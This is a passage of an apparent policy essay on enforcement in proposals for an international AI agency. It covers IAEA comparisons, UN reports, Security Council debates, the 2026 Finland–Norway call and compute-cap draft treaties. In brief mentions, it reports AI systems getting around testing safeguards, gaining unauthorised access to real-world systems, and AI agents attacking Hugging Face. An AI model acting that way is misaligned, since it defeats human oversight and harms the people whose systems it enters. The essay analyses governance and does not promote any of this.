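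This is a form of supply denial, and it too avoids the Council. The governments that control the chip supply chain could begin without waiting for anyone else. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain who would decide that a member was noncompliant, or how many members would have to agree. They say they leave aside the political feasibility of the ban and the rules needed to enforce it. The exporting governments would therefore decide who was noncompliant, and a country cut off from chips would have no neutral body to hear its objections.

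Export controls may also come too late. They stop a country from buying more chips, but they don't remove the ones already in its data centres, which may be enough for the forbidden training run. The plan also depends heavily on the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a small group of other countries first banning large training runs at home, then building a treaty on those bans. If the United States later broke the treaty, the remaining members would have to run the export controls without the government that has done most to restrict chip sales so far.

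### What these authors meant by enforcement

*International AI Institutions*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. It places the agencies proposed by Chesterman, OpenAI, and Ho and colleagues under "enforcement of standards or restrictions", Marcus and Reuel's agency under political consensus-building and norm-setting, and MAGIC under joint research. The review notes, however, that some joint projects would also bar everyone else from doing the same work.

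The enforcement model is broader than its name suggests. The review's non-exhaustive list of mechanisms for it includes bans, export controls, licences, monitoring and registers of important equipment, which can prevent or reveal a violation. The list includes no way to punish a government that commits one anyway. The 2023 proposals also emphasise prevention and detection, which helps explain how so many people could call for an IAEA for AI without discussing the Security Council.

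Some older proposals in the same group went much further. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a global watchdog with the legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build AGI. Turchin and colleagues proposed a UN-backed agency that they compared to a world government whose only task was containing AI. Nindler proposed an enforcement agency that could, in extreme cases, call on the Security Council's Chapter VII powers, including the use of force. Of these plans, Nindler's is closest to the IAEA's arrangement, and a veto could block enforcement in the same way.

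### Criticism from Chatham House and Carnegie

The best-known early criticism concerned inspections. Afina and Lewis (2023) replied to Altman and Guterres in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British policy institute Chatham House. They pointed out that nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of these. AI is mostly software with many everyday uses, and it becomes harder to contain as developers release more of it openly. They concluded that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They also argued that, as of June 2023, there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

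They preferred other models. They suggested releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, based on how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before companies can sell them. For an international body, they looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence, and the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly updates its technical rules. Neither organisation punishes governments, so this approach would avoid the Security Council by giving up coercion.

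Afina and Lewis credited the IAEA with helping to reverse most of the nuclear violations it had found, including, "thus far", Iran's. That view was reasonable in 2023, but the wars and the stalled referral since then have made it much harder to defend.

Supporters of an agency answer the point that AI is software by focusing on the computing power needed to train it. Training frontier AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Hausenloy and colleagues describe computing power as "easily detectable and already monitored". They cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies AI hardware, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. This is a good answer for the largest training runs but a much weaker one for finished models, which people can copy like any other file.

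The answer also becomes weaker over time. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 10^22 four years later. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold in response, but a lower threshold covers many more data centres, and eventually inspectors could not keep up.

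Other critics accepted that inspections might work but doubted that governments would agree to them in time. *International AI Institutions* reports that Drexel and Depp thought such intense oversight would be too difficult to negotiate. Sepasspour and Law pointed to the IAEA's slow growth. It began work in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after countries agreed the NPT in 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997, through the Additional Protocol. None of the 2023 authors thought the world had forty years to prepare for advanced AI, and OpenAI's founders thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

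In March 2024, Klein and Patrick wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the search for a single institution "has faded". They expected a "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. These bodies could have different tasks and members, and some could start work long before governments ratified a treaty. They also thought that competition between the major powers, and between the leading companies, would work against any global regulation.

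They acknowledged that with no single body in charge, gaps can open between institutions, governments become harder to hold accountable, and countries can choose whichever forum suits them. These drawbacks would be serious in a case of noncompliance. One body might find that a government had broken a rule, while another body with the means to respond would have no obligation to act on that finding. The IAEA's link to the Security Council is weak, but its Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Council.

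Klein and Patrick's position is closer to the 2023 proposals than it may seem. Ho and colleagues had already divided the work among four bodies, and Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that different governance models "need not be mutually exclusive". Klein and Patrick wanted part of the system to deter destabilising uses of AI and respond to them. The remaining dispute is whether any of the bodies should be able to inspect and restrict frontier AI. If one is given that power, its members still have to decide what to do about a government that refuses to comply.

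### What the same people proposed next

Marcus welcomed a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that supported audits, licences and international governance. He and Altman had supported similar measures at the Senate. Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was also one of Ho's co-authors. *Taking control* (2023), a follow-up to the MAGIC paper, proposes combining the laboratory with a global cap on computing power, so that the laboratory's researchers could study how to control powerful AI without racing anyone. A draft treaty on the cap followed the same year.

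Brundage, another of Ho's co-authors, described the inspections in more practical terms in his 2025 essay on Iran. He wants inspectors to make sure that chips are not disappearing from data centres and that nobody is smuggling out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, on thumb drives. His essay and Wasil's 2024 article both address enforcement, which the 2023 proposals had largely passed over.

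Altman also repeated the comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, with the ability to respond quickly as circumstances change. The 2023 post did not call for a quick response, and the IAEA's procedure did not produce one in either of Iran's referrals.

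## What the UN's own texts on AI say about enforcement, 2023 to 2025

The advisory body that Guterres announced in June 2023 started work that October and published two reports. Governments took up part of its advice in 2024 and 2025, and the Security Council held meetings on AI in each year from 2023 to 2025. This work gave the UN a scientific panel and a yearly forum on AI governance, but no power to punish governments, partly because UN members had agreed no binding rules on frontier AI. The advisory body's final report came closest, describing an agency with enforcement powers but not recommending its creation.

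### The interim report of December 2023

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had places for 38 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, who served in a personal capacity. Its terms of reference allowed detailed recommendations on a new international agency, so an AI agency modelled on the IAEA was possible from the start.

The UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023) chose no institutional model in its interim report. It listed seven functions that international AI governance should cover, whichever organisations carried them out, starting with regular scientific assessment and ending with compliance. The Advisory Body wrote that it could not rule out a need for binding rules and enforcement at the global level, but the compliance methods it suggested were mild. Governments could report on their own conduct, as they do when UN members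 review each other's human rights records. Global forums, partly inspired by the World Trade Organization, could help settle disputes.

The members also divided the work into 15 tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. Four of them concern rules and what happens when someone breaks them:

| Task | What it would involve | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Norm elaboration | Deciding whether AI needs treaties or non-binding frameworks, and negotiating them | 24–36 months |
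| Enforcement | Mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability | 36 months |
| Stabilisation and response | A shared capacity to respond to emergencies, including "off-switches" | 36 months |
| Monitoring and verification | Oversight to check that AI complies with international law | 36 months |

The Advisory Body uses "enforcement" in an unusually weak sense. None of the measures it lists under the term is a sanction, although a liability scheme might make those who cause harm pay for it. The off-switches sound much more forceful, but the Advisory Body did not say who would control them or what would happen if a government refused to install one.

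The ideas the members took from the IAEA were mostly about how it spreads technology to poorer countries and how its members reassure each other about nuclear safety and security. The safety work depends largely on voluntary standards and reviews by other countries. The Board's findings of noncompliance and its referrals to the Security Council come from safeguards, the part of the IAEA that the 2023 advocates of an agency had in mind.

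The Advisory Body's topics for consultation included what should trigger a "red line" for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, and how that line would be policed and enforced.

The United States, the permanent Security Council member with the most leading AI companies, replied in 2024 that any proposal for a new UN process, panel or fund was premature. It argued that AI researchers disagreed too deeply for a scientific panel to reach a real consensus, and that existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields (the Food and Agriculture Organization could look at food security, for example). It also asked the Advisory Body to make clear that its final report was expert analysis, not a recommendation for action in coming UN negotiations. These objections went well beyond enforcement, since they applied even to an advisory panel.

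### The final report and its hypothetical agency

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) came out in September 2024, after consultations that drew more than 250 written submissions. Its members recommended that the UN set up:

- a scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested groups, held twice a year
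- an exchange for comparing technical standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers and give them access to computing power
- a global fund to help countries that could not otherwise afford such resources
- a framework for the use of training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

None of these bodies could enter a data centre or penalise a government. In the policy dialogue, governments could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

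The members said they recommended no agency because their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for one with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers", and because they found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They therefore concentrated on what the UN could realistically do within a year. Some national leaders were more interested by September 2026, when Finland and Norway led a call for an international institution.

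They nevertheless ended with some thoughts on a future agency. Governments might need one, they wrote, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They suggested three possible signs that the time had come:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state
- indications that "superintelligence" was emerging, which they did not see in the systems of 2024

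The members acknowledged that AI is so fast and opaque that governments could respond too late if they waited for signs like these. They wanted experts to keep watch, and suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question. But nobody would have the job of declaring that the world had reached a threshold, and only governments could start formal negotiations. Monitoring and enforcement would then take about three years to set up, by the interim report's estimate. An agency begun at the first sign of uncontrollable AI therefore seems unlikely to be ready in time.

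The Advisory Body was also vague about how the agency would respond to a violation. The agency could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace and security, investigate reported misuse, verify that countries were keeping their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm. This list does not include enforcement as a separate item, although the members had named it a few paragraphs earlier as one of a stronger institution's powers. The nearest item is "reporting on serious breaches", but the members did not say who would receive the reports, whereas the IAEA's Statute names the recipients.

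The Security Council appears in a box on lessons from older institutions, where the members wrote that the IAEA offers "perhaps the most visible censure" of countries that fail to comply. They attributed this to inspections, monitoring and "the threat of Security Council action". This fairly describes Iran's position in 2006, but the box does not mention the veto. It puts the number of countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements at 182, and the five permanent members are not among them.

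The members drew lessons from the IAEA about coordination and monitoring. They did not propose that an AI agency refer cases to the Council, and they doubted that AI closely resembled nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. Governments also control much of the material needed for nuclear weapons, while private companies in several countries develop the most powerful AI.

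The Advisory Body wrote more favorably about ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, the two examples that Ho and colleagues had used in 2023. Neither depends on the Security Council. Countries can enforce ICAO's standards by restricting access to their markets, and the Task Force damages the reputation of countries that fall short. However, the Advisory Body presented both as ways to spread common standards and did not suggest that they could force a powerful government to stop a training run.

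### What governments took from the report

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Compact committed them to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, both of which the Advisory Body had recommended. They did not take up the idea of a future agency. The Pact deals with military AI separately, and there governments promised only to keep assessing its risks and opportunities.

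The General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Every year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can warn governments about a danger but cannot tell them which policy to adopt. The panel has no authority to enter data centres, demand company records or find a country in violation of any rule.

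The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others exchange experience, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules or judge how a country behaves. The resolution also restricts both bodies to the non-military domain, so a government could keep a military AI project off their agenda.

Guterres described the two bodies more ambitiously, telling the Security Council in September 2025 that they were practical tools to make AI "safer, more inclusive and more accountable" (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). They might help with accountability indirectly, because governments would find it harder to claim ignorance if the panel had reported that a type of AI system was dangerous. But the panel's job is to assess AI technology, while IAEA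 inspectors check what a particular country has done with nuclear technology.

The General Assembly held a first meeting of the Dialogue in New York the next day. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, writes that delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military ones. Follow-up sessions were planned for 2026 and 2027.

Later steps were mostly organisational. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over American objections, and their first report was due at the Dialogue's Geneva session that July. The Dialogue itself would produce a co-chairs' summary. Under these mandates, governments would not have to act on the report, whatever it found.

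### What speakers asked of the Security Council

The Security Council can act without an AI treaty or agency, because its Chapter VII powers cover any threat to the peace. The requests that governments and officials made of it when it discussed AI therefore matter.

The UN Security Council first debated AI on 18 July 2023, and most of the requests were modest. According to the official record of its *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres urged members to show leadership and work towards common measures for the transparency, accountability and oversight of AI. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body, inspired by the IAEA and other organisations, to run "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He did not say what the body should do about a government that ignored them.

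Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the most specific suggestion about the Council's own work. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts could help Council members make decisions. Zeng later served on the Advisory Body, whose seven recommendations do not include such a group.

The American representative went furthest on enforcement. He welcomed further discussion of "when and how to take action" if governments or other groups misused AI to undermine international peace. Such a discussion could naturally lead to Chapter VII measures, although he did not mention them. China's ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said the Council could study the use of AI in conflicts. He also accused unnamed developed countries of obstructing the technological progress of others. China was therefore unlikely to welcome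 a system that punished violations by withholding chips, even though it would avoid the veto.

Other members doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Brazil's ambassador warned against treating AI mainly as a security matter, since most of its effects would come from peaceful uses. He preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussions because every country belongs to it. Russia's ambassador questioned whether AI fell within the Council's purview, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). Switzerland's representative took a middle position, suggesting that the Council watch for threats from AI and take guidance from the Assembly's work on the law.

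The United States called the next meeting, on 19 December 2024. The preparatory note listed questions about how governments could ensure responsible development and prevent a patchwork of rules, and what safeguards military AI needed, but none about a country that broke the rules. Guterres again urged the Council to act decisively to establish international guardrails, according to the United Nations' *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that Russia warned against rules led by the West.

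The clearest request for enforcement and the clearest refusal both came at the third meeting, on 24 September 2025. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said that the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Michael Kratsios, the American delegate, said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His position would rule out most versions of an agency as well as a role for the Council. Two years earlier, under a different government, the United States had been willing to discuss when the Council should act on misuse.

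Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Bengio, one of the invited experts, told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so agreements on AI would need technical means to check compliance, as nuclear agreements do. He also supported international red lines and asked governments to go beyond existing forms of accountability. But he did not explain in his briefing how the Council should respond if verification showed that a permanent member had broken an agreement.

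The Council adopted no resolution on AI at any of the three meetings. The closest it came to a formal text in this period was a presidential statement of 21 October 2024, drafted by Switzerland, that committed it to considering scientific advances more systematically. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members and does not bind anyone as a Chapter VII decision does.

Security Council members could agree on more in the General Assembly. On 16 October 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to Security Council Report, every Council member except Russia voted in favour, including the United States and China. Russia could not block the resolution because no state has a veto in the Assembly. The resolution affirms that international law, including the UN Charter,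 applies to military AI, which makes it harder to claim that AI lies outside the Council's authority. However, it creates no new way to enforce the law.

### Why the drafters left enforcement out

The drafters' explanation, that an agency would have been premature, probably accounts for most of the gap. UN members had no binding limits on frontier AI to enforce and had not agreed that they needed any, so the Advisory Body would have had to design penalties before anyone had decided what to prohibit. In its reply to the interim report, the United States firmly opposed even weak proposals, which suggests that a stronger one would have failed.

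The restriction to civilian AI is a weaker explanation. The Advisory Body wanted the UN's AI office to focus on civilian uses, and the Assembly wrote a similar limit into the 2025 resolution, which helps explain why the Panel and the Dialogue do not cover weapons. But the IAEA also inspects civilian programmes, and its Board can refer violations to the Security Council. An AI agency that inspected only commercial data centres could also refer violations. The Advisory Body itself thought that civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI were hard to separate.

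The explanation based on consensus drafting is an inference from how the UN works, and it fits some of the documents much better than others. The Assembly adopted the Compact and the 2025 resolution without a vote, so their drafters had good reason to leave out anything a major government would fight, such as a procedure for punishing governments. Klein and Patrick's warning about competition between the major powers also supports this explanation. The Advisory Body had more freedom. Its members wrote as individuals and described the final report as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail. They did not need approval from a permanent member of the Security Council to mention the veto, although some held government posts and may have been cautious as a result.

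The claim that the drafters avoided the veto on purpose is harder to test. The Advisory Body did not give this as a reason when it explained its decision against an agency. It did say that it was "mindful of the shortcomings of the United Nations system", which could mean the veto, but could just as well mean slow procedures or a lack of money. Its members almost certainly knew about the problem with the veto, because Russia had used its own over North Korea only six months before the final report, in which they praised the threat of Council action.

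The members described what a future agency might do, including verifying compliance and reporting serious breaches, but did not say whether those reports should go to the Council. Their view that an agency was premature does not explain this omission very well, since one more sentence could have addressed it. They may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the permanent members, or they may have given little thought to the last step of a procedure for an agency they had already decided against.

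## The 2026 call by Finland and Norway for an international institution

Two years after the Advisory Body deferred the idea of an agency, a group of national leaders took it up. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement at UN headquarters in New York. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carried 22 names at its launch. It suggests an international institution for frontier AI but specifies no sanctions and does not mention the Security Council.

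The signatories were reacting partly to recent events. They wrote that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Infocom, a Greek technology site, links this to the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

### The three requests

The signatories address a different group in each request:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks.
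2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The second request is for "mandatory" testing, but it does not call for governments to require testing by law. A company can commit itself to testing, but only a government can oblige the company's competitors to test as well. The tests would also come before deployment, so a developer could train a dangerous system and keep it in-house without testing it.

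The third request commits UN members to very little, since they could explore an institution and decide against it. Stubb was somewhat firmer in the Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and encouraged UN members to act so that such bodies would exist. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any global testing regime. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to Infocom. The call therefore includes no ban on training runs for anyone to enforce.

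### Standards, verification and a meeting

The institution would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording leaves much about each of the three functions unspecified.

The signatories don't say whether they want the standards to be binding or voluntary. The difference matters for enforcement because a government that ignores a voluntary standard has not violated an obligation.

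"Enabling" verification is also weaker than verifying. IAEA inspectors do the checking themselves, whereas an AI institution could enable verification by designing tests or training evaluators and leave the checking to governments or private auditors. Stubb's Finnish wording differs slightly, calling for bodies that could set standards and monitor their verification. Under either wording, someone else might do the inspections, and neither wording covers a government that turns inspectors away.

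The third verb, "convene", is the closest the text comes to a response. But the trigger for a meeting is a capability threshold, meaning a level of what an AI system can do, and a company could cross one without breaking any rule. The meeting would therefore serve more to warn of dangerous technology than to deal with violations. Suppose the institution sets a threshold at the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A company that passed every required test would still cause a meeting if it released a model above that level, while a company that skipped its tests on a weaker model would not.

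Calling the meeting could still be useful, because governments could hear the evidence together, agree on precautions and press the developer's government to restrict the model. If the institution could call the meeting on its own authority, it would not need the nine votes that a disputed Security Council meeting requires. But the developer's government could stay away or refuse to restrict the model, and the call by Finland and Norway includes no agreed next step for the other governments.

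The proposed institution could only respond by holding another meeting. This is a good deal worse than a Security Council referral if no permanent member protects the country in question, because the Council could order sanctions, as it did on Iran in 2006. The difference is small if the country is itself a permanent member, since a referral would probably also end without binding action. The institution's members could take the matter to the Council themselves, but the call does not require them to.

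A capability threshold also creates a timing problem that a compute threshold mostly avoids. Inspectors can estimate the computation in a training run from the number of chips and how long they run, so they can warn governments before training ends. Evaluators generally have to test a system to learn what it can do, so the model might already exist by the time governments meet.

The call also leaves open who would decide whether a system had crossed a threshold. The UN's new scientific panel could supply some of the evidence, but it could not demand access to an unreleased model. The panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

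### No permanent member on the list

The list published on 21 September contains leaders from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, bringing the total to 22 names. Most of the countries are European, but Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

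China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the call. Press counts of the signatories vary slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch. Infocom reported 22 countries, but may have included the Commission in its count. It also noted that Britain and France had not signed. France signed a separate declaration in Paris in November, which several of the same governments supported, so it is easy to mistake France for a signatory of the September call.

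The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse. The signatories already had some leverage without the permanent members, since ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based in the Netherlands, but they did not propose using that leverage.

### Why Stubb left the form open

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026), citing an interview with the Norwegian outlet VG, reports that Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA. The comparison fits the standards and partly fits the verification, but not the response to violations, because the call has no equivalent of the IAEA Board's findings and referrals.

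Stubb himself also preferred a new body like the IAEA, within the UN. But according to Infocom, he told POLITICO that he had left the form open so that some people's reservations about the UN would not hinder the initiative. He wanted to build momentum and eventually bring in the United States and China, and he thought certain safeguards would serve both countries' interests.

Leaving the institution's form open is a sensible way to collect signatures, but it also postpones the question of enforcement. A body within the UN could have a formal duty to report to the Security Council. The founders of a body outside the UN would have to devise some other arrangement, perhaps one that avoided the veto.

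Støre also wanted the G7 and the G20 to do more. He thought the UN's remit was broad and that these smaller groups could be more focused. The G7 includes the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so any of them could hold up a decision there too.

### From the launch to the end of November

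Other statements followed within about two months, and none of them set out a penalty for a government that breaks the rules.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it contains on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call by Stubb and Støre | Nothing |
| 21–22 September | Guterres's welcome and his General Assembly speech | Nothing beyond a request for independent oversight |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | No sanctions, but a promise to clarify liability for large-scale harm |
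| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | Nothing in the joint call; Macron separately suggested a condition on market access |
| 24 November | Guterres's remarks to the Security Council | Accountability for companies, but no penalty for governments |

Guterres welcomed the call the day it launched. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), he praised Stubb and Støre's leadership and repeated their three verbs, but added nothing about violations.

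The next day he made a slightly different request to the General Assembly, asking governments to work towards "a multilateral AI risk management framework, supported by credible and independent oversight" (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). A framework was easier to accept than an agency because it need not involve a new institution. He also urged the leading countries to share information on emerging risks and to cooperate on testing. The Security Council heard from AI executives the following day.

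#### The Paris declaration

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty participants, some by video. They included leaders from eight other countries, the American Treasury secretary, researchers, and executives from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists its government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. France was therefore the only permanent member of the Security Council to sign that day, although British and American representatives took part in the meeting.

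The French presidency's summary, reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), is more detailed than the September call. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering malicious uses and loss of control, and a public repository for non-sensitive results. They also promised to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut those systems down.

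Governments in turn promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. Clearer rules could eventually make a company pay for damage, but they would do little about a government that ordered or protected a dangerous project, and a court can award damages only after the harm has happened. The French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

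Macron went further two weeks later in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed the declaration and that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. This was the closest anyone in these discussions came to a penalty, and it would bypass the veto, like the import restrictions Ho and colleagues described in 2023. However, France cannot set the terms of access to the EU's single market on its own, and Al Bayan noted that no official EU representative took part in Paris.

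#### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework "within the next year" that was "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The hosts' joint call asked governments only "to begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX.

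Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing AI risks. Guterres also did not want one model for every country. In his opening speech, he asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

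"Independent and credible oversight" could mean anything from outside experts who review a company's tests to inspectors who check on governments. Guterres suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. Overseers might well find that a government had broken its commitments, but his reported remarks do not cover what they could do then.

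Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, had a more practical idea. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that she wanted AI companies to pay if one of their agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that she wanted an off-switch as a condition of buying their products. A small country could require such a switch in its contracts without the Security Council, but only for the systems it buys, and it could not stop a training run in the United States or China.

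#### Guterres at the Security Council

The Iranian outlet Javan Online reports that on 24 November Guterres told the Security Council it had a special duty to keep rivalry over new technologies from destabilising international peace. He said the countries most capable in AI had the most responsibility, and asked for direct communication channels to prevent miscalculation.

The UN Secretary-General again proposed a framework with independent oversight. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*, he argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the manufacturers responsible, and that AI companies should face the same standard. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that he wanted a legally binding agreement only for autonomous weapons. In these accounts, he did not ask the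 Security Council to enforce the framework or suggest how the Council should act if a permanent member ignored it.

### Whether to start without enforcement

The best argument for leaving enforcement out is that more countries will join. Chesterman warned in 2021 that stronger institutions would have fewer members. An institution that begins with testing and advice also offers something to countries with no frontier developer. Gill said that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government with no such team has good reason to join for the help alone.

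A weak institution can also start sooner. The Advisory Body estimated that enforcement would take about three years to set up, while Guterres wants his framework within one year. Governments can compare test results and report incidents while still arguing about penalties. They will probably need common tests before they can agree on what counts as a violation.

The American government had already rejected centralised international control of AI, so an enforcement clause would almost certainly have kept the United States out. Cooperation on incidents looks more achievable. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris talks, and shortly before the September call he had announced an American proposal to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

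The signatories had left out enforcement in the hope of bringing the two countries in, but neither had joined by late November. Neither was on the September list, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either made a commitment at Bridgetown. The newspaper also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that both countries had stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. Two months is a short time, though, and Stubb may still be proved right.

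Enforcement may also be harder to add later. Governments would have to agree to be bound by it, and those with the most advanced AI would by then have more to lose. Even the IAEA did not get stronger inspection powers for forty years. In the meantime, a company or country that follows the standards has to pay for testing and accept delays, while a rival that ignores them does not. Guterres has warned of a race to the bottom on safety, and voluntary standards do little to protect cautious participants from one.

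The call provides for neither sanctions nor findings of noncompliance, and the lack of findings may be the bigger loss. An institution could announce publicly that a government had failed to test a model or report an incident, and other governments could act on that without the Security Council. Some of the 22 signatories might have refused even this, because governments dislike being publicly named as noncompliant. The Paris repository could supply part of the evidence, but nobody is yet responsible for comparing the published results with what each government promised.

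## Draft treaties that cap AI training

The draft treaties and similar plans published since 2023 have detailed rules, and several list ways to detect a violation, but they contain little on penalties. This gap is easier to spot in a treaty than in an essay, because a treaty normally has separate articles for its rules and for breaches of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on controlling AI hardware, divides international AI agreements into three parts: rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. The paper covers only the technical mechanisms.

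### The compute-cap treaty

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023), Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the MAGIC proposal, published a complete draft treaty to limit AI training worldwide. Miotti hoped its fourteen articles would serve as a template for world leaders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also credits the draft to Akash Wasil, who later studied the IAEA and the OPCW for lessons about AI.

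Under Article II, each party prohibits developing, possessing or using AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Above a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits. Parties also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation goes into them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept the 10^24 limit in its 2025 draft agreement and added an Executive Council, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

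GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, almost certainly exceeded the cap. A country that joined with such a model on its servers would have had to shut it down or start out in violation. Countries with the leading developers, above all the United States, were the most likely to face that choice.

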